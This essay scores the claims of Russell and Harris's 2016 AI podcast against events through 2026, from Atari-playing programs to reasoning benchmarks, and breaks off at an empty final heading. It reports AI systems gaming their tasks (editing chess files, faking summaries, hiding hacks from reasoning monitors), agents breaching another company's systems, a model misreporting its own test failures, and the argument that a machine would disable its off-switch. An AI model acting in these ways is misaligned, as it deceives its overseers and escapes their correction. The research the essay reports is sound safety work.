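# Stuart Russell and Sam Harris's 2016 podcast "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", checked against later events

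## What the episode said and how its claims can be scored

"The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" is episode 53 of Waking Up, the podcast that Sam Harris has hosted since 2013 and now calls Making Sense. Harris, an American writer and neuroscientist, interviews Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about how general machines' abilities might become, whether anyone would understand such machines, and what happens if people give them the wrong goals. Sam Harris (2016) dates the episode to 23 November 2016 on his own site, while podcast feeds date it to 24 November. Harris gives its length as "90 minutes or so".

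The episode came out six years before chatbots based on large language models reached the general public. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then learns to follow instructions. Much of what Russell and Harris said about future machines therefore concerns kinds of systems that neither had used. By December 2026, there was a decade of events to check their claims against.

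### The two speakers in 2016

Most students of AI knew Russell through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. It first appeared in 1995 and was the standard text in the field by 2016. Russell held a chair in engineering at Berkeley and an adjunct professorship in neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco.

Three months before the episode, he had also become head of an AI safety research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), which opened at Berkeley in late August with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that smaller funders included the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Russell sat on the institute's science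 advisory board. The centre worked on the value alignment problem, which is how to make sure that machines pursue what people want. Open Philanthropy said it chose Russell because it knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

Russell spoke with unusual authority, but he also had a stake in the matter. He had just raised five million dollars to study the danger of AI, which gave him a reason to describe it as serious. He may instead have raised the money because he already thought it was serious, and we can't tell from the record which is true. This is one more reason to judge the claims by later events rather than by the speaker's standing.

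Harris had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and was best known for his books on religion and ethics. He was not an AI researcher, but he had spent part of 2016 on AI risk and gave a talk on it at the TEDSummit conference in June (Harris, 2016). *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarised the talk for the Future of Life Institute on 7 October, soon after the recording came out. Listeners who heard the podcast in November could have heard his argument a few weeks earlier.

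That case rests on three assumptions Harris made in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He concluded that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves. Those machines would then improve themselves, risking what the mathematician I.J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Harris did not expect the machines to turn malicious. He compared their likely attitude to that of builders towards ants, which builders don't hate but kill when they have to build where the ants live.

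Harris also held that the speed of progress makes no difference to the conclusion, because any progress at all will get there in the end. This also assumes that progress will not level off somewhere below human ability. Improvements can continue for ever and still have a limited total. If each is half the size of the one before, they never add up to more than twice the first. Harris pointed to the human brain as proof that matter can produce general intelligence. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks building it is impossible, but it does not show that the methods of 2016, or of any other year, lead there.

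His indifference to speed is also relevant to the podcast, because the free part of it contains no dated forecast. In the talk, Harris called it "a total non sequitur" to answer worries about AI by saying that it is 50 or 100 years away. He borrowed an analogy from Russell, in which an alien civilisation announces that it will arrive in 50 years and people start preparing immediately. The 50 years are part of a thought experiment about urgency, not Russell's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. Russell gave estimates of that kind on other occasions.

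### How much of the conversation is open to checking

The first 37 minutes of the episode are free, and the rest is for subscribers. A machine-generated transcript of the free part is available, but it has errors. For example, it gives 1860 instead of 1960 as the date of a warning published by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things).

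Errors that leave a sentence looking sensible are more worrying than a date like that, which will mislead nobody. For instance, if the software transcribed "might" as "will", it would turn a guess into a forecast. It is safer to judge a claim by what the speaker argues over a whole passage than by a single word.

A longer recording of the conversation is also on sale as Harris's audiobook *The Dawn Of Artificial Intelligence*, published by SAGA Egmont. It runs 1 hour, 15 minutes and 45 seconds and has no transcript. That is about 15 minutes shorter than the "90 minutes or so", so the public part is between two fifths and half of the whole, depending on which length is used.

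Harris's episode page lists E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story about people who depend on a machine for everything until it breaks down, among the stories discussed. It does not come up in the first 37 minutes, so the two men must have discussed it later, but the page doesn't include what either of them said about it.

On 22 November 2022, Harris's podcast published an audio documentary on AI in which the filmmaker Jay Shapiro combined new commentary with extracts from old episodes (Making Sense, 2022). Russell appears in it, discussing the value alignment problem, alongside the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and several others. Any extracts from the subscriber part of his 2016 episode would add claims to score, but the available evidence does not show that the documentary includes any. The machine-written summary in Summify's *Making Sense of Artificial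 Intelligence* mentions a 1951 radio talk by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, a 1959 checkers program that learned to beat its author, and Wiener. All three already come up in the public part.

Every claim scored as the episode's own therefore comes from the first 37 minutes. Russell has written and spoken a great deal about the same questions elsewhere, but that doesn't establish that he told Harris the same things, because a speaker can be more careful on one occasion than on another. A date he gave in a later interview does not count for or against the episode.

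### What the speakers meant by their terms

Narrow AI is capable in only one domain. A program that plays the board game Go at champion level but can do nothing else is narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "human-level AI" in the episode, has the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the TED talk, Harris described general intelligence as "an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains". This definition is similar but less demanding, because a machine could move easily between many domains and still lack some ability that every adult has.

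A superintelligence is a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Harris had used the word a little more loosely on stage, where he imagined a superintelligent machine "no smarter than your average team of researchers" but a million times faster. In one week, it would do a little over 19,000 years of intellectual work, which he rounded to 20,000. Speed alone may not make a machine superintelligent, because a machine that is incapable of having a certain idea won't have it by running faster. Scoring should therefore use the stricter definition, which is based on breadth and quality of performance.

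None of these definitions mentions consciousness, and the speakers set that question aside. The danger they had in mind comes from a very competent machine pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it feels anything. The episode's claims can therefore be scored without deciding whether today's systems are conscious.

### The claims, sorted by kind

The public part contains seven claims that later events can support or undermine. They differ considerably in how easily they could be proved wrong, so this section sorts them by type before looking at the outcome. A description of 2016 states how things were at the time. An ordering claim puts one ability before another without giving a date. A possibility is a claim that something may happen or may already be happening, while a prediction is a claim that it will happen. An argument draws a conclusion from premises, often in the form "if machines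 become like this, then that follows".

| Claim in the public part | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems are becoming general | Description of 2016 | Evidence that the systems of the time did not carry over from one task to another |
| Human-level AI is at most a notional stage | Argument | A machine that matches people evenly at everything and stays there |
| Routine intellectual work will come before creative science | Ordering claim | Machines that do original science while routine office work is still beyond them |
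| A self-feeding growth of capability may have begun | Possibility | Nothing, as worded |
| People will not accept unexplained decisions | Prediction | Wide and willing use of systems that cannot account for their decisions |
| A wrongly stated goal is dangerous in a very capable machine | Argument | Very capable machines that reliably act on what people meant |
| Concern about AI will grow | Prediction | Level or falling concern |

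When the speakers called human-level AI a "notional stage", they meant that machines are unlikely to pause at that level. Computers already beat people at arithmetic and chess, so a machine that matched people at everything else would immediately be ahead overall. The claim that learning systems were becoming general relied on a then-recent example, a single program that learned to play many different Atari video games.

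The claim about self-feeding growth, in which AI helps to produce better AI and the process repeats, is the clearest case of a statement that deserves little credit even if it turns out well. Someone who says "we might see" such a process is right if it appears and is not wrong if it doesn't. Scoring the claim would require a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means it happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave self-feeding growth a 60% chance would score 0.16 if it happened and 0.36 if it did not, while one who gave it 5% would score about 0.90 and 0.0025. Both could truthfully have said "we might see it", so a listener could not use the outcome to work out which forecast the speaker had in mind.

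The claim that machines will do routine intellectual work before creative science also has no date, but it gives an order that could have turned out the other way round. If the order is right, the speaker has shown some understanding of which tasks are hard for machines, and if not, he was wrong about something specific.

A claim can also be too easy if it extends a trend that the speaker is helping to drive. In the autumn of 2016 concern about AI was already rising, and both speakers were working to raise it further, Russell with a new research centre and Harris with a widely watched talk. Predicting that concern would grow therefore took only modest foresight, though the prediction could have failed, since concern about other technologies has faded.

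### Rules and verdicts

The cut-off for events is December 2026. Words are read as a listener in 2016 would have understood them, and where a word has two readings, the one used for scoring must be stated. For example, people may complain about unexplained decisions and still go along with them every day, so the same facts could support or refute the prediction, depending on what "accept" means.

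The ordering claim needs a similar precaution. Ordinary workplaces usually adopt machines years after the machines can do the work in a laboratory, because of cost, law and habit. Comparing what machines can do in science with how much clerical work they have taken over would therefore be unfair. The scoring has to use the same measure for both, either ability or adoption.

There are five verdicts:

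- Borne out: events match the claim in the plain sense of its words.
- Partly borne out: a substantial part of it matches, or a weaker version does.
- Not borne out: events contradict it.
- Unresolved: the claim could still go either way, usually because the situation it describes has not yet arisen.
- Not scorable: no event could have contradicted it.

Later events don't determine whether an argument is sound, so a verdict on an argument applies only to its observable consequences. The claim about wrongly stated goals concerns a very capable machine, so trouble with weaker machines supports it without settling it, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute it. A claim that something is possible can be scored "borne out" if it happened, though for little credit, but can never be scored "not borne out". A description of 2016 is scored on whether it was accurate in 2016. It is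 more interesting if the trend it describes continued, but it would not be false if the trend later stopped.

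## How general and how inventive machines have become

Russell's main evidence of growing generality was DQN, an Atari-playing program made by the London company DeepMind. DQN received only the screen image and the score, with no information about the rules or which shapes were enemies. Russell told Harris that it became superhuman at most of the games within hours. He overstated both how well DQN played and how fast it learned, though later programs reached the standard he described.

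### How DQN learned, and how well

DQN learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The Q in its name is a function that estimates how many more points a player can expect after making a given move in a given situation, with later points counting slightly less than immediate ones. DQN used a neural network to make this estimate for each joystick move from the last four frames, and it usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It occasionally moved at random so that it could find better moves than the ones it currently rated highest.

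For a move a in a situation s, a correct estimate satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the points the move earns, s′ is the situation it leads to, a′ stands for any move available there, and γ is a discount just below 1. Whenever the two sides differed, training adjusted the network slightly to narrow the gap. Both estimates start out as nonsense, but r is real. Over millions of adjustments, the value of a point spreads backwards from the move that scores it to the earlier moves that made it possible.

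Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order adjusts to the current situation and forgets earlier ones. DQN therefore stored its last million experiences and trained on random batches of 32. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that DQN played far worse without this store. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) used the same store size and batch size in a faster version of the program.

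*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) reported the results. It scored DQN in 49 games on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN scored above 75, which the paper counted as human level, on 29 games. It matched or beat the tester on only 23, just under half. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get a long series of actions right before earning any points, it did no better than random play. DQN also needed far more than a few hours of play to learn each game. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 38.5 days of continuous play.

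Later programs made the two halves of Russell's statement true at different times. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) noted in *Agent57* that by 2019 two programs, R2D2 and MuZero, were beating the human benchmark on 52 and 51 of a larger set of 57 games. Their program, Agent57, was the first to beat the benchmark on all 57. It earned an internal bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which kept it exploring when the score didn't move, and it adjusted how much to explore and how far ahead to look as it learned each game. But it used up to 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* pointed out that this was longer than Atari games had existed.

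*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, which learned to predict how a game would unfold and used those predictions to plan its moves. After two hours of play, about as much practice as the human tester had, it beat the tester on 14 of 26 games. "Superhuman at most games within hours" was then true, five years after the podcast, but only just. The 26 games leave out *Montezuma's Revenge* and several others that had defeated earlier programs, and Badia and colleagues warned that the human scores may understate what people can do. DeepMind's next program, MEME, needed less play to learn the full set of games. At *Alien*, it averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had averaged about 3,100 after a billion (*Human-level Atari 200x faster*, 2022).

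### One technology for many tasks

Russell used DQN to support a broader claim, that one technology would learn many different tasks with slight modifications. DeepMind had used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but it trained a new network from scratch for each one, so the network that mastered *Breakout* had learned nothing about *Pong*. Each trained network was still narrow AI, even though the learning method was general. Russell's description of 2016 was accurate because he was talking about the technology. A listener who took him to mean that a single trained system could already do many things would have been misled.

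He named convolutional and recurrent networks, the obvious choices in 2016. A convolutional network passes small pattern detectors across an image, so it can recognise an edge or an eye anywhere in the image. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, in which early items tend to fade.

Seven months after the episode, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each word in a text, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is and takes an average weighted by relevance. It can directly connect words hundreds of pages apart if the text fits into the model's working window. During training, it processes all the words at once instead of one after another, which let companies train much larger networks on much more text.

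Large language models are built on this design, and they made the trained network itself more general. To predict the next word of a cookery book, a physics paper or a computer program, a network has to pick up something about cooking, physics and programming. One trained network could then do many tasks, and users could switch between them by asking. In 2022 DeepMind returned to Atari with Gato, a single transformer that played the games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Generalist Agent* that it reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato was mediocre at many of them, but it used the same weights for all of them, which DQN could not do.

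By autumn 2026 models were also good at games that nobody had trained them to play. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, said that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. DQN, by contrast, had needed weeks of play to learn each game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

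Russell was therefore right that a common technology would spread across tasks, and the trend went further than his example suggested. He did not foresee the type of network or, more importantly, where the generality would come from. Systems became general mainly by learning from what people had written, and trial and error became a later stage of training. DQN had suggested that future systems would start from nothing and learn each task by trial and error. Few people in 2016 expected text to play this role, and in 2019 Russell still listed real understanding of language among the missing breakthroughs.

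### Is human-level AI a mirage?

Harris called human-level AI a mirage because machines already surpass people at some tasks, so a machine that caught up at the rest would be ahead overall. Russell partly agreed. The argument depends on machines' abilities being uneven, and they have turned out to be very uneven.

It does not show how long the weakest abilities take to catch up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time across closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets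 four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. It is more revealing that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual judgement, found a similar weakness. In one example, people can see at once that a man in a black beanie is the only one in a group looking to the right, but a leading model could not. Letting models work as agents, in repeated steps, reduced some kinds of error. Over 387 tasks, cases of misidentified objects, people and roles fell from 181 to 147. But cases where a model assumed that things overlapping in a flat picture were lined up in real space barely changed, from 102 to 101.

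AI models still fall short of employees at office work, according to tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standard on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still did not meet the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

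Epoch, a specialised research group, would send back work that scored 82%, which is below what it expects of people it has hired for the job. That standard is demanding, and many capable adults would fail it too. Hong and colleagues removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, called the model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick thought the remaining gaps were no longer about simple errors. The mistakes Epoch found in planning and judgement fit this view, but the miscounted coffee mugs do not.

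The claim that human level is only a notional stage is partly borne out. Machines passed people in one ability after another without stopping at the human level. By December 2026 none had matched people evenly at everything and stayed there, which would have counted against the speakers. No machine has the full range of human abilities yet, so it is unresolved whether one that does will "at once" be superhuman. "Mirage" also suggests something that vanishes as people approach, but people have spent years working with systems that are far better than them at some things and worse at others.

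### Reading a book and rethinking a science

Russell thought a machine might be able to answer an undergraduate's questions about a book well before one could do science that reworks our concepts. Judging by exam results, machines gained the first ability in about 2023. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba had matched people on SQuAD, a Stanford University reading test, but its answers were short phrases copied from a single paragraph. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a much broader ability. GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an undergraduate admissions test.

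GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which includes essays on poems and fiction. So in March 2023 the model could answer questions about what a text says, but was weak at explaining how the text works as literature. Two months later Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a model the whole of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed, and the model found the change in 22 seconds.

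Some of the weakness in interpretation remained in 2026. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W.H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors. But when it explained why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it gave confident readings without checking what Auden had said about them.

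The strongest evidence that machines can now do creative science comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (*Understanding AI*, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He found the proof with Claude. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

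In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge (*Live Science*, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute bears on how inventive the agents were because it is about who had the idea, though nobody disputes that the agents carried it out.

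Both were problems that people had already posed. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Someone who invents a new framework has no such statement to work toward and must discover that the existing concepts are the obstacle. But mathematicians have often had to invent new concepts to prove old conjectures, so a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence of inventiveness. It does not establish that a machine can replace the concepts of a science without being asked.

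Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test for this ability, as *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The date is well chosen because Einstein already had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had had the geometry of curved spaces for decades, but he had not yet treated gravity as the curvature of space and time rather than as a force. In 1911 he used the idea he had to predict how much the sun bends starlight, and his figure was half the correct one.

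The test would be hard to run, because text from before 1912 is scarce compared with what models now train on, and a few later sentences left in by mistake could reveal the answer. Epoch AI ran a smaller test of the same kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them, so their results are weak evidence of how well they can invent.

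Machines could answer questions about books by 2023, and at the end of 2026 there was still no clear case of one reworking the concepts of a science, so the order Russell predicted holds as he worded it. The broader version, that routine intellectual work comes before creative science, holds up less well. Claude helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics in the same month that Epoch found no model fit to replace its staff. How easily people can check the result seems to predict the order better than how creative the work is. A highly original proof can be easy for a computer to check, while judging an everyday chart may take a person with good taste.

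### Whether a self-feeding explosion has begun

The podcast also includes the remark that self-reinforcing growth in capability may already have begun. The most widely used measure of the pace of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models' horizons at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

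Steady doubling alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own progress, since companies were also rapidly increasing their spending on computers and staff. If AI were speeding up its own progress, the doubling time should shorten, and it has. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019, and its later estimate is shorter. But faster growth in spending could also shorten the doubling time, and METR has since moved to harder tasks, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

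In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and the company has an interest in how capable its product appears. Even if the figure is right, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The gain could be larger if Claude also helped with the rest, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking its work.

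A feedback loop of some strength therefore existed by late 2026, but people still led most of the research at Anthropic, and Epoch's test suggests that inventing new methods was among the hardest parts to automate. None of this shows that the process had begun in 2016, when DQN's successors were learning video games and people were designing the next version by hand. The remark was only that the process may have begun, so it cannot be scored.

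## Whether people can understand machines and give them the right goals

Training, rather than a programmer, produced the rules DQN used to choose its moves. It produced them as more than a million numbers, and no engineer could look at those numbers and say why the program had moved left. Such a system is a black box, meaning that its makers and users can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other.

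Russell gave Harris three reasons to worry about black boxes. When one fails, engineers have trouble finding the fault. People who are denied parole, credit or medical treatment need to know why, and they can't learn this from a black box. Opacity also weakens the usual reassurance that designers will build the machines they want, because designers can't be sure they have done so if they can't see how a machine works. Russell predicted that people would not accept systems that couldn't provide explanations for their decisions.

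### Whether people insisted on reasons

Ordinary users did not insist on explanations. Nobody could explain in detail how ChatGPT arrived at its answers, but 800 million people were using it every week in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell's examples, though, were decisions that people have to live with, while anyone who dislikes a chatbot's recipe can ignore it.

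Courts and hospitals have also tolerated opaque systems. In July 2016, four months before the podcast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the company kept its formula secret. The court required a written warning about the score's limits and did not allow the score alone to determine a sentence. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Doctors have long accepted results in place of explanations. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, for example, because trials show that it helps, though nobody fully understands how.

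Lenders face stricter rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants turned down by a US lender have a right to know the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in 2022 that lenders could not avoid this duty by saying their model was too complex to explain. But the duty dates from the 1970s, so it is not a response to AI.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation responsible for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers credit scoring and predictions of reoffending, but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates under its rules for medical devices.

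Explaining a decision requires much less than explaining how the machine works. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that saying how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can find that out without knowing how the system works internally, by changing the inputs and running it again.

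The prediction was partly right. Most listeners would have taken "accept" to mean "go along with in practice", and in that sense it was wrong, because huge numbers of people accepted unexplained systems. A weaker version holds, because European lawmakers came to require reasons for some decisions about individuals, including two of Russell's three examples.

### What researchers can see inside a model

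Chatbots will explain their own answers on request, but the explanation may be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another while it answered a question. When it added 36 and 59, some features represented the rough size of the sum while others determined that it had to end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it instead described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

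The method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers have since looked inside models for the causes of cheating, and *Breaking Bad* (2026) attributes it to internal "going badly" activations. Findings like this could help developers catch a model that is about to cheat. But they can't rule out unwanted tendencies in a large model, because researchers would have to understand the whole model to do that, not just the part they traced. Russell's worry about designers therefore still applied in late 2026, and it is more serious if designers are also likely to ask for the wrong thing.

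### The argument about goals

In 1960, after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat Samuel, Norbert Wiener warned that if people start a machine they can't interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his family. Russell also imagined asking a machine to cure cancer. In the version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the machine gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. Russell's tax example doesn't involve a machine. Legislators have spent centuries closing loopholes, and people who want to pay less keep finding new ones.

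The argument has four premises:

1. A capable machine pursues the goal that people give it.
2. People leave things out when they state a goal.
3. The machine finds routes to the stated goal that people did not foresee.
4. People cannot correct a machine that is capable enough.

If all four are true, a badly stated goal could do lasting harm without any malice on the machine's part.

Wiener feared that machines would act too fast for people to correct them, whereas Russell expects a machine to resist correction. In a later interview, the AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he said that a sufficiently intelligent machine is "not going to let you switch it off". Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first. If the chance of being switched off is 10%, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 0.01, its expected score rises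 to 0.99, so it scores higher on average by disabling the switch, even if it has no wish to survive. This calculation assumes that the machine knows about the switch, can disable it, and has a goal that gives no weight to people's wish to use it. Russell's proposal, the assistance game, removes the last assumption.

People leave things out when they give instructions. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell used the example of a passenger who says "Take me to the airport". A human driver knows that this does not mean driving 200 miles around a collapsed bridge and arriving an hour after the flight has left, even though the passenger would not think to say so.

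### How often models game their instructions

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means meeting the letter of a stated goal in a way its author did not want. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of its 123 runs. The instruction did not say to win by playing chess, though the experimenters' intent may have been unclear because the game was hopeless.

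Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran a broader test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most settings. Telling models to avoid a specific trick reduced the gaming but did not end it.

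Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so a 170% increase would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% in the others. Companies use this kind of training to make models better at mathematics and programming, so gaming rose along with ability. The researchers could not tell whether the training had rewarded particular cheats or taught a style of reasoning that leads to cheating.

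As of autumn 2026, newer models were still cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. Most tasks made clear that the user expected honest work but included a way to cheat. In one, an agent had to use only visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. An agent that noticed the pointer counted as cheating only if it tried to read the file.

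Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leaders in Epoch's October test of office work, had rates of 47% and 46%. Rates also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories but cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating, but not reliably. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the rest.

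These results clearly support the premise that people state goals incompletely, since the tasks relied on common sense to rule out cheating, as most real instructions do. They support only a weaker form of the premise that machines pursue the goals they are given. The models often pursued a high score at the expense of what the user wanted, but not relentlessly. In CheatBench's chess task, changing one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating.

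Planted opportunities are weak evidence of whether machines find routes that nobody foresaw, because the researchers put the routes there. Real incidents are better evidence. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic had to roll back a training run after agents learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In another case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Reward gaming contributed to these breaches.

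### What happens when developers penalise shortcuts

Punishing a model for the shortcuts it admits to can lead it to take more of them without saying so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

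If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, those the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. A developer who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

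Misleading reasoning can also arise when nobody penalises it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming tasks with graders that could be fooled. In runs that included a common penalty for keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour, the model learned to fool the graders while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

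### Whether people can still correct them

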